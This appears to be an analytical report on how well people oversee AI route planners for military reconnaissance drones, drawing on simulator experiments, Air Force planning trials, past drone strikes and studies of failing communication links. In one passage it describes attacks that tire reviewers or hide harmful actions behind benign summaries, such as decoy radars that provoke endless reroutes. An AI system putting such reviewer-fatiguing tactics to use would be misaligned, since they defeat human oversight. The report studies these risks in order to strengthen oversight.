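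Automating route choice doesn't always save time. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of U.S. Air Force simulator experiments. In the first, participants took longer to complete routing tasks at the highest level of automation because they spent time verifying the planner's imperfect recommendations. In a later experiment, some participants with a highly automated planner missed a routing error that came after a run of correct routes, perhaps because they had come to trust the planner and stopped checking.

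### Changing authority during a mission

A planner could have more authority when operators are busy and less when they are idle. Engineers call this adaptive automation if the software adjusts the authority, and adaptable automation if the operator does.

Ruff and Calhoun describe experiments in which the software took over more of an image-analysis task when the operator's performance dropped. Participants did better on that task and others than when the level of automation stayed fixed, and they preferred the adaptive version. But the software raised the level more often than it lowered it. Participants tended to perform better at a high level because the automation was helping them, which made the threshold for lowering the level harder to meet. When the researchers made it easier for the level to come down, performance was still better than with a fixed level.

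A further test makes it less clear why this worked. The level changed according to performance for one group and on a timetable for another. The two groups, 24 people in all, did not differ significantly. The changes themselves may have kept people alert, although the experiment was small and the timetable produced fewer changes.

When operators could set the level themselves, they were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the display but took slightly longer to analyse images. Highly extraverted operators tended to choose veto, while less extraverted operators tended to choose consent. An armed force that leaves the choice to operators may therefore end up with different safeguards on two identical missions. These experiments varied authority over images, so they are only indirect evidence about routing.

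Operators can also change part of a route without taking over the whole flight. Ruff and Calhoun tested a control that let an operator bend the next stretch of a drone's path on the map with a stick and throttle. Participants could usually draw a complex path in less than a minute, and the researchers estimated that this would take 90% less of their attention than flying the path by hand. If fog covered one valley, the operator could redraw that stretch and leave the rest to the planner.

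The main danger of changing the planner's authority is that the operator loses track of who is in charge. In the Air Force experiments, participants first assigned tasks to drones and then chose routes. They worked faster when both steps had the same level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun attribute some of the difficulty to mode errors, which occur when a person acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. An operator who has just watched one drone turn by itself may assume the next will too, even though it is waiting for approval.

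This is a drawback of letting the planner turn away from threats unless the operator vetoes it, while requiring consent for shortcuts. A fixed rule for each kind of change would be easier to remember than levels of authority that shift with the operator's performance, and the display could mark each proposal "will turn in 30 seconds" or "waiting for you". If authority has to change in flight, it also helps to ask the operator first, because the Army pilots tested by Vogl and colleagues understood the situation better after handoffs they had approved. An operator facing three countdowns may have no time to answer, so the planner also needs a default that the crew agreed on before take-off.

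## What happens to oversight when plans arrive faster?

An operator who has to approve every new plan can keep up only if the plans arrive slowly enough. The replanning interval is the time between one new plan offered for review and the next. It determines how much of the operator's time reviewing takes up:

share of time spent reviewing = review time ÷ replanning interval

| Time spent on each review | Plan every 30 seconds | Plan every 45 seconds | Plan every 120 seconds |
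|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 17% | 11% | 4% |
| 10 seconds | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| 20 seconds | 67% | 44% | 17% |
| 40 seconds | 133% | 89% | 33% |

These figures leave out the operator's other tasks. In a busy version of the OPS-USERS simulation that Clare analysed in 2013, operators spent about 45% of their time identifying targets, answering messages and doing other work unrelated to planning. If performance declines when operators are busy more than 70% of the time, as some studies suggest, they can spend only 25% of their time reviewing plans. That allows 7.5 seconds per plan if plans arrive every 30 seconds, about 11 seconds if they arrive every 45 seconds, and 30 seconds if they arrive every 120 seconds. A 20-second review fits only if plans arrive at least 80 seconds apart.

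Cummings and colleagues report that the OPS-USERS software could typically generate a plan that scored better than the current one every 10 seconds. An operator who spent 20 seconds on each plan would fall further and further behind.

When plans arrive faster, operators can work harder, skip plans or check each one less carefully, and the last of these is the hardest to notice. If plans arrive every 30 seconds and the operator cuts each review from 20 seconds to five, utilisation (the share of time spent reviewing) falls from 67% to 17%, just as it would if plans came a quarter as often. Utilisation, like fan-out, can therefore look better when the operator checks less.

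### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

The best evidence on replanning intervals comes from the OPS-USERS simulator. In the experiment with 31 participants described earlier, the researchers held back new plans until the next scheduled prompt. Cummings and colleagues concluded in their 2010 analysis that rapid replanning can cause high workload, which in turn worsens the whole system's performance. Other results from the simulator complicate this conclusion.

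| Participants | Prompt interval | Effect on workload | Effect on the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 in the first experiment | 30, 45 or 120 seconds | Higher with more frequent prompts | Worse with rapid replanning |
| The nine who consistently followed the prompts | 30, 45 or 120 seconds | No significant difference | Less area searched and fewer targets found at 30 seconds than at 120 |
| 31 people in a later, busier experiment | 30 or 45 seconds | Above 70% utilisation for almost the whole mission at 30 seconds, mostly at or below it at 45 | No significant difference |
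| 29 people who could change the interval | Started at 30, 45 or 120 seconds | No significant difference | Fewest targets found, and least time tracking them, when the interval started at 30 seconds |

The nine operators who followed the prompts did worse at 30-second intervals than at 120-second ones. Overload is a poor explanation, since they were busy only 44% of the time on average. They may have done worse partly because frequent new plans left the vehicles less spare time for searching. The difference is also statistically fragile, because the interval had no significant overall effect when the researchers analysed the nine together with the obedient operator.

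The busier of two OPS-USERS experiments is better evidence of overload. It had twice as many targets as the other, and its vehicles moved five times as fast. Each of its 31 participants completed two ten-minute missions. They intervened more often when plans arrived every 30 seconds than when plans arrived every 45 seconds, but their missions went no better.

Clare explains this with a simulation model in which an overloaded operator sees poor results, intervenes more, and gains less from each intervention. In one run, the operator began to help less at about 80% utilisation. But Clare built the model to make interventions lose value above 70%, so the run illustrates the explanation without testing it.

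Even the slower prompts in that experiment left little time for checking. If other work took about 45% of the time and total utilisation was at most 70%, participants spent no more than about 11 seconds per 45-second interval on plans, including any time spent creating search tasks. The experiment can't show how many bad plans they missed.

### Operators who stopped following the prompts

The 22 participants in the first experiment who did not consistently follow the prompts performed worse than those who did. They also had a higher workload, according to *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010), so following every prompt was less work than working against the planner, at least in this simulator.

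It isn't clear whether ignoring the prompts caused the poor results, or whether people who found the planner unhelpful both ignored its prompts and did poorly. One participant complained that the software "doesn't have same priorities I do". Such an operator may have good reason to ask for another plan, but asking repeatedly won't help if the planner's scoring formula stays the same.

The 2010 analysis also linked poor performance to negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft, which the participants with military experience tended to have. Attitudes have probably changed now that drones are common, but an armed force shouldn't assume that its operators will review plans as fast as the software produces them. Even if a log records that a planner offered 20 plans in ten minutes, the operators may not have opened any of them.

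### Less time for each decision

A deadline can also harm oversight when there is only one decision to make. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds per decision in the same kind of vehicle-choice task as the 200-mission experiment described earlier. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload.

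Showing more of the adviser's reasoning increased accuracy and trust but did not offset the effects of the shorter deadline. A plausible reason is that explanations also take time to read. If a planner adds three paragraphs of reasons to a route with a 12-second countdown, the operator may have more to approve and no better chance of checking it.

Time pressure also affects how people judge AI answers more generally. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) cites Hermanns and Teubner's finding that people in a hurry relied more on mental shortcuts and became worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones. The problem was worst when the task was complex or the AI gave unreliable advice, which is when a check is most useful.

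Borghoff and colleagues also describe an experiment in which AI assistance improved the assessments of military intelligence analysts who were short of time and brought their probability estimates closer to those of experts. The assistance was of limited use when the available information was ambiguous or contradictory. A hurried operator may therefore do better with an AI planner than without one and still be a weak safeguard against its mistakes.

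### The DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force has tested how quickly AI can plan in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The second and third rounds took place in Las Vegas in 2025. DASH 2 covered matching weapons to targets, and DASH 3 covered whole courses of action, which can include reconnaissance, refuelling and routes. Neither was a test of drone routing, but they show how many plans software could soon give the people who have to approve them.

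| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time the software took | Under 10 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time people took | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Quality of the software's plans | About as accurate as people's | 97% viable for the best tool |
| Quality of people's plans | About as accurate as the software's | 48% viable |

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software in DASH 2 generated 30 times as many options as teams without it. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Major General Robert Claude gave a much smaller ratio in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, saying the software produced ten courses of action and the people produced three. The two comparisons may use different counts, such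 as options per session and options per problem.

Reviewing 6,000 solutions for 20 seconds each would take more than 33 hours, so the software would probably rank them and show only the top few. People would choose from that shortlist without knowing what the ranking had left out, much as the operator of a short-sighted planner never sees the routes it didn't evaluate.

Some of the plans in DASH 2 were also wrong. Claude said that they "weren't necessarily completely viable" and gave an example in which the software had chosen a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A reconnaissance planner could make the same mistake by sending an infrared camera to look at a bridge through thick cloud. The Department of War says that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share to more than 90%. Without that change,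 someone had to identify the invalid 30%.

DASH 3 went better. The tools handled fuel, timing, risk and routing, and the organisers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. But the simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The result therefore doesn't show that the tools had learned to avoid the kind of mistake Claude described.

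The gap between 97% and 48% compares the best of several tools with people's overall performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people sometimes forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had carefully reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance in the same material so that its software could use them.

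Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out. Newer tools may well do better. But the figures have a more basic limit for human oversight, because they cover how well people and software produce plans and leave out how well people review them. Measuring review would require the share of bad machine-made plans that people rejected.

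The 48% figure is a reason to measure that share. People who produce poor plans may still recognise them, because judging a plan is often easier than making one. But a person who doesn't know what a radio jammer can do may miss an error in a plan that relies on one, especially when the plan arrives complete and in under a minute.

### Who gets the time saved?

Supporters of faster planning argue that it frees people for decisions that need judgement. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) propose using AI to shorten the 72-hour cycle in which the U.S. military plans each day's flights. They expect planning to become faster and more flexible and to need fewer staff, without losing quality or human judgement. They point to an Army corps where 20 people with an AI system did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people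 in 2003. But the air-planning tool they propose does not exist yet, so its benefits are untested. If the gain comes from cutting staff, there will also be fewer people to notice mistakes.

Some DASH 3 participants described the benefit in similar terms. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave the team a starting point. Nguyen, who had been sceptical, came to trust the tools more. People who treat a plan as a draft have a reason to read it closely, which they may not have if they only have to approve or reject it.

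Opponents expect approval to become a formality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, often demands more than users can manage. Developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as a separate matter. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the result, in which repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. Reviewers can do this unnoticed for a long time before a serious error gets through.

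Users of AI tools describe something similar, though less extreme. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants said that under time pressure they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced its output. But they also checked more carefully when the stakes were high. These participants were not drone operators, and an operator watching three aircraft may have less freedom to choose which outputs to check.

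The DASH 3 times show how both outcomes are possible. Suppose people take 19 minutes to make a plan and a commander takes five more to review it, while software makes a plan in one minute.

| Arrangement | Planning | Review | Total | Review's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People plan | 19 minutes | 5 minutes | 24 minutes | 21% |
| Software plans, same review | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% |
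| Software plans, longer review | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 91% |
| Software plans, brief review | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 33% |

The commander could double the review time and still finish in less than half the original time. But once the software does the planning, human review, which used to be a small part of the work, accounts for nearly all the remaining delay. A force that wants a higher tempo, meaning a faster move from sensing to decision to new action, can then gain much more by shortening the review than by improving the software.

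The people reviewing the plan may also need more time than before. Staff who spend 19 minutes making a plan know which roads they ruled out and which reports they doubted, and a commander can ask them about those decisions. When software makes the plan in a minute, the reviewer has to work this out from the display.

The evidence supports the opponents when software sets the pace. The most frequent prompts did not produce the best missions in any of the OPS-USERS experiments, and Tatasciore and Loft's participants used advice less well when they had less time. The supporters' case holds if a force decides how long a review should take before it decides how fast the whole process should run.

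### Asking less often

Batching is the simplest way to protect review time. The software holds back routine changes and presents them together at longer intervals. The OPS-USERS experiments in effect tested this, because the researchers held back plans that the software could have offered sooner. Lengthening the interval from 30 to 45 seconds lowered workload in the busier experiment without making the mission significantly worse.

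Waiting for the next prompt delays better routes, however. If a better route can turn up at any moment, the average delay is half the interval between prompts, or 15 seconds when prompts come every 30 seconds and a minute when they come every 120. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 750 metres on its old route in the first case and three kilometres in the second. In the first OPS-USERS experiment, nobody could destroy the vehicles, so late plans did less harm than they might in a real operation. A batching system would need to let urgent warnings through immediately.

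Operators could also set the pace themselves. Clare and colleagues gave 29 people a dial that set the time between prompts anywhere from one second to six minutes, or turned the prompts off. Each person supervised three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

| Starting interval | Median of the average intervals people used | People who never changed it |
|---|---|---|
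| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 12 of 29 |
| 45 seconds | 45 seconds | 13 of 29 |
| 120 seconds | 93 seconds | 8 of 29 |

The dial seems to have helped people manage their workload, which no longer differed significantly between the starting intervals. It did not improve performance overall. Many people stayed close to the setting they were given, and missions that started at 30 seconds had the worst results for finding and tracking targets. How often people opened new plans did not depend on the starting interval, so the prompts may have been a distraction. A designer who offers a dial still has to choose the default carefully. Very long intervals have a different problem, since people generally didn't wait the full 120 seconds before replanning, possibly because they were bored.

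Another option is to interrupt the operator only when a plan is clearly better, as OPS-USERS normally does with the 10% threshold described earlier. Small improvements can still add up, because the software always compares the new plan with the one in use. The experiments on prompt intervals replaced this rule with a timetable, so they don't show whether 10% is a good threshold.

### Approving limits instead of plans

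The software could instead ask for approval according to what is at stake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes signs that approving every action is already straining users of commercial AI agents. It cites Microsoft's proposal to a U.S. government consultation that agents refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

If a drone operator receives a new plan every 30 seconds, 120 arrive in an hour, and spending ten seconds on each takes 20 minutes. If the software referred only 12 of them, the operator could spend 100 seconds on each in the same total time. But the software has to select the 12 that matter, and a planner with no record of a missile battery may class a route past it as routine.

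An enemy could also exploit the approval process. The Singapore report cites work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks that tire reviewers with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. On a reconnaissance mission, an enemy could switch decoy radars on and off to trigger one new route after another, then move a real battery once the operator had begun to approve the routes without checking them.

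Limits agreed in advance reduce the number of requests further. Before take-off, a commander might allow a drone to change its route freely for 20 minutes, as long as it stays south of the river, keeps 10 kilometres from every known battery and reaches the bridge by one o'clock. The operator then approves one set of limits instead of 40 routes, while there is still time to think about them. These limits work only for dangers that someone foresaw, so the operator still needs a way to stop the drone when something else goes wrong.

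Borghoff and colleagues tested one form of limited permission in a simulation of two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a coast against an intruding drone. The software could start a mission only while it had both a confirmed threat and a person's authorisation for the same target. The authorisation expired after 15 seconds, but the software could issue the mission more than once before then. It started no mission in any of the 60 runs in which the evidence was conflicting or badly timed, or the mission was unauthorised.

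This is good evidence that software can enforce an expiry time, but weak evidence about oversight by people, because the researchers fixed the "human" decision before each run. The test also exposed a timing flaw in the system, which treated a confirmed threat as valid for a full ten seconds even if the camera evidence behind it was already about two seconds old. The right expiry time depends on the age of the evidence and on the task. Renewing a 15-second permission throughout an hour-long reconnaissance flight would take 240 approvals and bring back the problem that the limits were meant to solve.

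For the plans that people still approve, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several ways to prevent rubber-stamping. Reviewers can form their own view before they see the recommendation, and give a reason whether they agree or disagree. Both steps make each review longer, so they suit a few important decisions better than a plan every 30 seconds. A supervisor can also audit a sample of approvals afterwards. If an operator approved 120 plans in an hour, studying six of them for two minutes each would take 12 minutes and would not delay any drone. The audit would come too late to stop those six routes, but the supervisor could find out before the next flight that the operator had stopped checking.

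## How does oversight hold up when crews are dispersed and links fail?

Most of the experiments described so far put one operator, one planner and one display in the same room, with links that never failed. A real reconnaissance mission is spread across several sites, with a launch team, a distant crew that flies the drone, analysts elsewhere who study the video, and the unit in the field that asked for the pictures. They communicate by chat and voice and share some of the video, so the people at each site know things the others don't.

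Suppose the planner sends a drone to the bridge by a longer eastern route because of a radar reported at 21:00. Planners like those described earlier show their reasons, if at all, on the operator's display, so the other sites see only the results.

| Site | What it receives | What it knows about the route |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The map, the proposed route and any reasons on the display | The planner is avoiding a radar |
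| Analysts | Video and chat messages | The camera is viewing the bridge from a poor angle |
| Requesting unit | Reports, and sometimes live video | The drone is late |

The requesting unit may have watched the radar drive away an hour ago. But it doesn't know the radar is causing the delay, so it has no reason to report that the radar has left. A one-line explanation in the shared chat, such as "going east to avoid the 21:00 radar", would let any site correct the planner. Similar short explanations helped RoboLeader's users reject bad suggestions.

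Several sites can be a better safeguard than one, but only if they judge independently. If three sites each catch 60% of bad routes, and each checks for itself, all three will miss a bad route 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. If two of them trust the operator's message that the route is fine, the miss rate rises to 40%, the same as for a single site.

### Uruzgan and Kabul

Two American strikes in Afghanistan show how dispersed crews can misread surveillance video. Neither involved AI routing, and people decided what the drones watched.

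On 21 February 2010, helicopters fired on three vehicles carrying about 30 civilians in Uruzgan province. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. A crew in Nevada had been watching the vehicles through a Predator drone and had concluded they carried insurgents on their way to attack American and Afghan troops.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official inquiry, found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that weighed against an attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also blamed the command posts, writing that they had failed to give the ground commander "the evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not a hostile threat" (quoted in CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*). Some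 of the evidence against an attack therefore existed beforehand but did not reach the commander. The US Air Force (2010) summarised the problems as discrepancies in communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making among air and ground units.

On 29 August 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, three days after an attack at the city's airport killed 13 Americans. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that seven of the dead were children and a strike cell in Qatar made a series of assumptions over eight hours. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people. He found no violation of law but blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of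 law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs.

Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the review also found evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch. Investigators who know how a strike ended will find such evidence more easily than a crew watching live. Two minutes is also very little time for someone at one location to notice a child, convince people at another and stop a launch.

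Said warned against drawing wider conclusions from what he called a "very unique" strike, carried out quickly and under high threat. But Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises profound questions about the methods behind the whole programme. Outsiders can't settle the argument because the full report is classified. Two disasters are too few to show how often dispersed crews make such mistakes, but they do show how a first interpretation can survive at several sites at once. That could happen just as easily on a flight that only collects intelligence.

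If someone wrongly labels a car hostile, a planner like OPS-USERS will keep sending drones back to it. The extra footage may then feel like evidence that the car is hostile, although every visit followed from the same mistake. To break the cycle, someone has to be free to question the label as well as the route.

Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that the military carried out the Kabul strike without Maven, the Pentagon's project to analyse drone video with AI. A member of the Maven team claimed that the ten people killed would have lived if the project had not been delayed. Software that spotted a child might have helped, but only if the strike cell had noticed the alert and trusted it over what the cell had assumed for eight hours.

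### When messages arrive late

Even a crew that shares everything it knows depends on its communication links. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises American forces to assume that jamming, cyber attacks or anti-satellite weapons will leave connections poor or absent in most future operations.

The most detailed test of how poor links affect a supervised group of drones is an MIT thesis, *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments* (Southern, 2010). Southern ran 3,780 ten-minute missions in OPS-USERS, with four vehicles and a ground station. Testing people in so many missions would have been impractical, so Southern wrote a program to play the operator. The program took an average of 5.2 seconds to review a plan and changed 32% of the plans, like the people in the earlier experiment who had consistently followed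 the planner's prompts.

Southern compared three networks. In the first, the ground station and all the vehicles could communicate directly with each other. In the second, the vehicles formed two groups that could reach each other only through the ground station. In the third, messages travelled in one direction around a ring. Each link had a delay of zero to ten seconds. With the longest delay, a message on the ring could take 40 seconds to arrive, and a message and its reply took 50.

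| Average over all delays | Fully connected | Two groups | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched | 61.2% | 61.2% | 60.7% |
| Targets found | 54.2% | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| Time that found targets stayed tracked | 92.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| Hostile targets destroyed | 28.1% | 27.3% | 19.5% |

Any delay hurt searching slightly, reducing the area searched and the targets found by about 2 to 4 percentage points, but longer delays did no further harm. Tracking got steadily worse as delays grew. Raising the delay on each link from zero to ten seconds cut the share of time that targets stayed tracked by about 4 percentage points in the two better networks and 15 in the ring network.

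The need for approval probably explains much of the difference. A vehicle with no assigned task searches on its own. But after each visit to a known target, the operator has to approve the next visit in a new plan, and the vehicles then have to agree on which one will go. Every step requires messages, so a system that requires consent each time it renews a routine task will be among the first to degrade when links slow down.

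Southern also tested whether replanning more often could make up for bad links, and found no evidence that it could. Short replanning intervals improved tracking and reduced searching whether the links were good or bad.

The weak point is the simulated operator. Southern compared it with real people only under perfect links, and only against the experiment that had supplied its settings. In that comparison, its results did not differ significantly from theirs in area searched, targets found or hostile targets destroyed. The simulated operator also behaved the same way however late its messages were, which may not be true of people. In the OFFSET exercise, a swarm commander's longest spell of overload came while the network kept failing. Southern recommends repeating some of the missions with human operators.

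The study also covers only slow links, since every message eventually arrived. It can't show what happens when a drone hears nothing at all.

### An override that comes too late

With a slow link, the operator sees where the drone was some time ago, and the order takes more time to reach it. The drone keeps flying for the whole of this period:

distance flown before the override takes effect = speed × (age of the picture + time to decide + time for the order to arrive)

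Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres per second and the operator needs 20 seconds to decide. With a perfect link, the drone covers one kilometre before it turns. In the worst case on Southern's ring, the picture is already 40 seconds old when the operator sees it, and the order takes another 10 seconds to arrive. The total delay is 70 seconds, in which the drone covers 3,500 metres. If the border was three kilometres ahead in the picture, the drone has crossed it by the time the order arrives.

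Delay is especially damaging to a veto. If the drone starts a 30-second countdown when it proposes a new route, transmitting the proposal and the operator's objection both use up part of that time.

| Delay in each direction | Time the operator has to check and object |
|---|---|
| None | 30 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 15 seconds | None |

If messages take 15 seconds each way, an operator with a 30-second window to veto a proposal can't object in time. The operator won't know this if the display starts its own 30-second countdown when the proposal arrives. The display should show the last moment at which the operator can send an objection and have it reach the drone in time. If the link is too slow for that, the planner should wait for the operator's consent before acting or keep to limits agreed before take-off.

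A late override can also be worse than none. An operator who sees a drone heading for a village might order it to turn left. If the drone has already passed the village when the order arrives, the turn could take it back over the houses. An order such as "stay west of the village" is safer because it still applies if it arrives late. The drone could also discard orders older than a set age and request new ones.

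If an order never arrives, the operator may not find out for some time. A drone that keeps flying north after being ordered to turn might have missed the order, rejected it or not started to turn yet, and each case calls for a different response. A useful display would therefore distinguish "sent", "received" and "turning". Otherwise the operator could mistake an accepted order for a completed one, as language models did in the tests by Ramos Silva and Burke.

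### What the drone should do in the meantime

A drone that loses contact needs a rule that the crew chose in advance. None of the common options is safe in every case.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the last approved route | The crew can work out where the drone is | It can't avoid a new threat |
| Circle and wait | It does nothing new without permission | It burns fuel and is easy to find |
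| Return home | The crew probably gets the drone back | Anyone with a jammer can end the mission |
| Keep replanning | It can avoid threats and finish the task | Nobody can see or stop a bad route |

The best-known trials of the last option were part of CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a programme run by DARPA, which also ran OFFSET. CODE was meant to operate by consent while links worked. DARPA describes aircraft that recommend actions to a supervisor, who approves or rejects them or asks for more data. The trials tested what the aircraft would do once the supervisor could no longer answer.

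In three weeks of tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft searched for targets protected by simulated air defences. A human commander set their objectives. When the organisers cut communications and GPS, the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" and continued without live human direction, according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). For the final demonstration in February 2019, the team flew six RQ-23 Tigershark drones alongside up to 14 simulated aircraft. DARPA (2019) says earlier drones returned to their last programmed mission after losing contact, while those with CODE could share information and adapt to new threats and targets.

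DARPA calls the demonstration a success, but its announcements don't include how many targets the aircraft found, how many mistakes they made or how they compared with drones that simply followed their last orders. The final demonstration had only four runs. A system that failed half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding in all four, so even four perfect runs would be weak evidence of reliability. The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, which would fly about ten times as far during the same loss of contact.

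"Mission plan intent" also covers only what the commander told the aircraft before the link failed. If the commander learns five minutes later that the convoy has taken another road, the aircraft will keep searching the original one.

The strongest argument for a simpler rule is that it makes the drone's position more predictable. After ten minutes without contact, a drone flying at 50 metres per second could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last known position. Other crews would have to keep clear of a large area, and friendly air defences might not recognise the drone. If it may leave its approved route only to avoid a threat, and by no more than five kilometres, the crew still knows roughly where to look.

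When the link fails, a good compromise for a reconnaissance drone is probably to fly the last approved route, allowing small detours around threats, and go at an agreed time to a place where the link is likely to work. The right choice depends on the mission. A drone near a tense border might have to turn back at once, while one looking for survivors after a flood could reasonably keep searching.

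A simple program can enforce such limits without a link. Grosvenor and colleagues describe an older design, the Simplex architecture, in which a more capable but unproven controller flies the aircraft until the aircraft nears its safety limits, when a simpler, verified controller takes over. They argue that a learned model's own confidence can't serve as this safeguard, because the model can be wrong with high confidence in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

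### A large model far away or a small one on board

The decisions a drone can make alone also depend on which model it can carry. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the most capable models need more memory and power than most drones can provide. A drone therefore has to reach them over a link that an enemy can jam. Smaller models run on the drone itself but can do less. GovAI expects armed forces to use both, and expects the most sophisticated autonomy to appear first on remote computers and on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft.

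GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best will fit on most drones in one to three years at the earliest, if current trends hold. That estimate covers only whether a drone could carry such a model. The model would also have to work fast enough and cope with smoke, decoys and unfamiliar ground.

*Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026) compares some measured drawbacks of three ways to run a drone's vision-language model: on a remote computer, on the drone, or split between them, with the drone processing the image and the remote computer working out the answer.

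| Where the model runs | Computing time per request | Computing energy from the drone's battery | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote computer | Shortest | None for the model | No answer |
| Split | About 2.1 seconds | About 15 joules | No answer |
| On the drone | About 2.8 seconds | About 26 joules | Still works |

These times exclude data transmission, so a slow link could cancel the remote computer's speed advantage. The differences hardly matter for routing. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers about 140 metres in 2.8 seconds, which is dangerous when dodging a power line but trivial when choosing between two roads to a bridge. The quality of the answer and the chance of losing the link matter much more.

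The survey *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026) finds that most research drones that navigate by language still depend on a link to computers on the ground, and that in the few attempts to run the models on board, the models responded too slowly for practical flight. Object detection also loses quality on small computers, where the best available models perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, according to Steckler (2026) in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*.

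Jamming also affects oversight differently in the two designs. If the planner is a large remote model, a jammer cuts off both the planner and the operator, and the drone falls back on whatever simple rule the crew gave it. If the planner is on board, the jammer cuts off only the operator, and the drone keeps choosing routes that nobody can check. The temptation to let it continue alone grows as the onboard model becomes more useful. *Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) lists reduced human oversight among the risks of swarms that operate without outside computers.

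A planner may also behave differently on the drone than it did in the laboratory. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) tested small models on questions about drone missions, and the best answered 77.65% correctly. The same model file ran roughly 12 to 17 times slower on a drone's computer than on a Mac, and some of its answers changed. Three of the four specialised decision models never answered a question on the drone's computer. An operator who learned in a simulator how the planner behaves could therefore find that it behaves slightly differently on the drone. The paper recommends testing the exact file on the exact computer, which would catch these differences before the operator encounters them.

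Another solution is to protect the link. Steckler describes a growing number of drones in Ukraine that are connected to their pilots by fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. The cable keeps a person in control, but its length limits the drone's range, so it is of little use to an aircraft that has to cross a province.

### What the public knows about Maven

The best-documented AI system in military use is Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for intelligence and targeting. In ISR, it mostly brings data together. CSIS reports that the version used by the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and showed them on one map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting such data and 3% analysing it.

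Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) says that every American regional command uses Maven. CSIS estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users, but this assumes that the total has kept doubling every six months, as Palantir, the software's main builder, claims.

Maven comes close to assigning drones. When a user picks a target, it can rank the aircraft and weapons available for a strike by time, distance and fuel, much as IMPACT compared vehicles for a surveillance task. But CSIS doesn't describe Maven plotting reconnaissance routes, so Maven's record can't show how well people oversee an AI that does.

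A shared map could partly solve the problem seen in Uruzgan, where evidence did not reach the ground commander. But it also creates a new danger, because every site would see the same mistake at once. If software labels a tractor as a tank, three sites may agree only because they all see that label.

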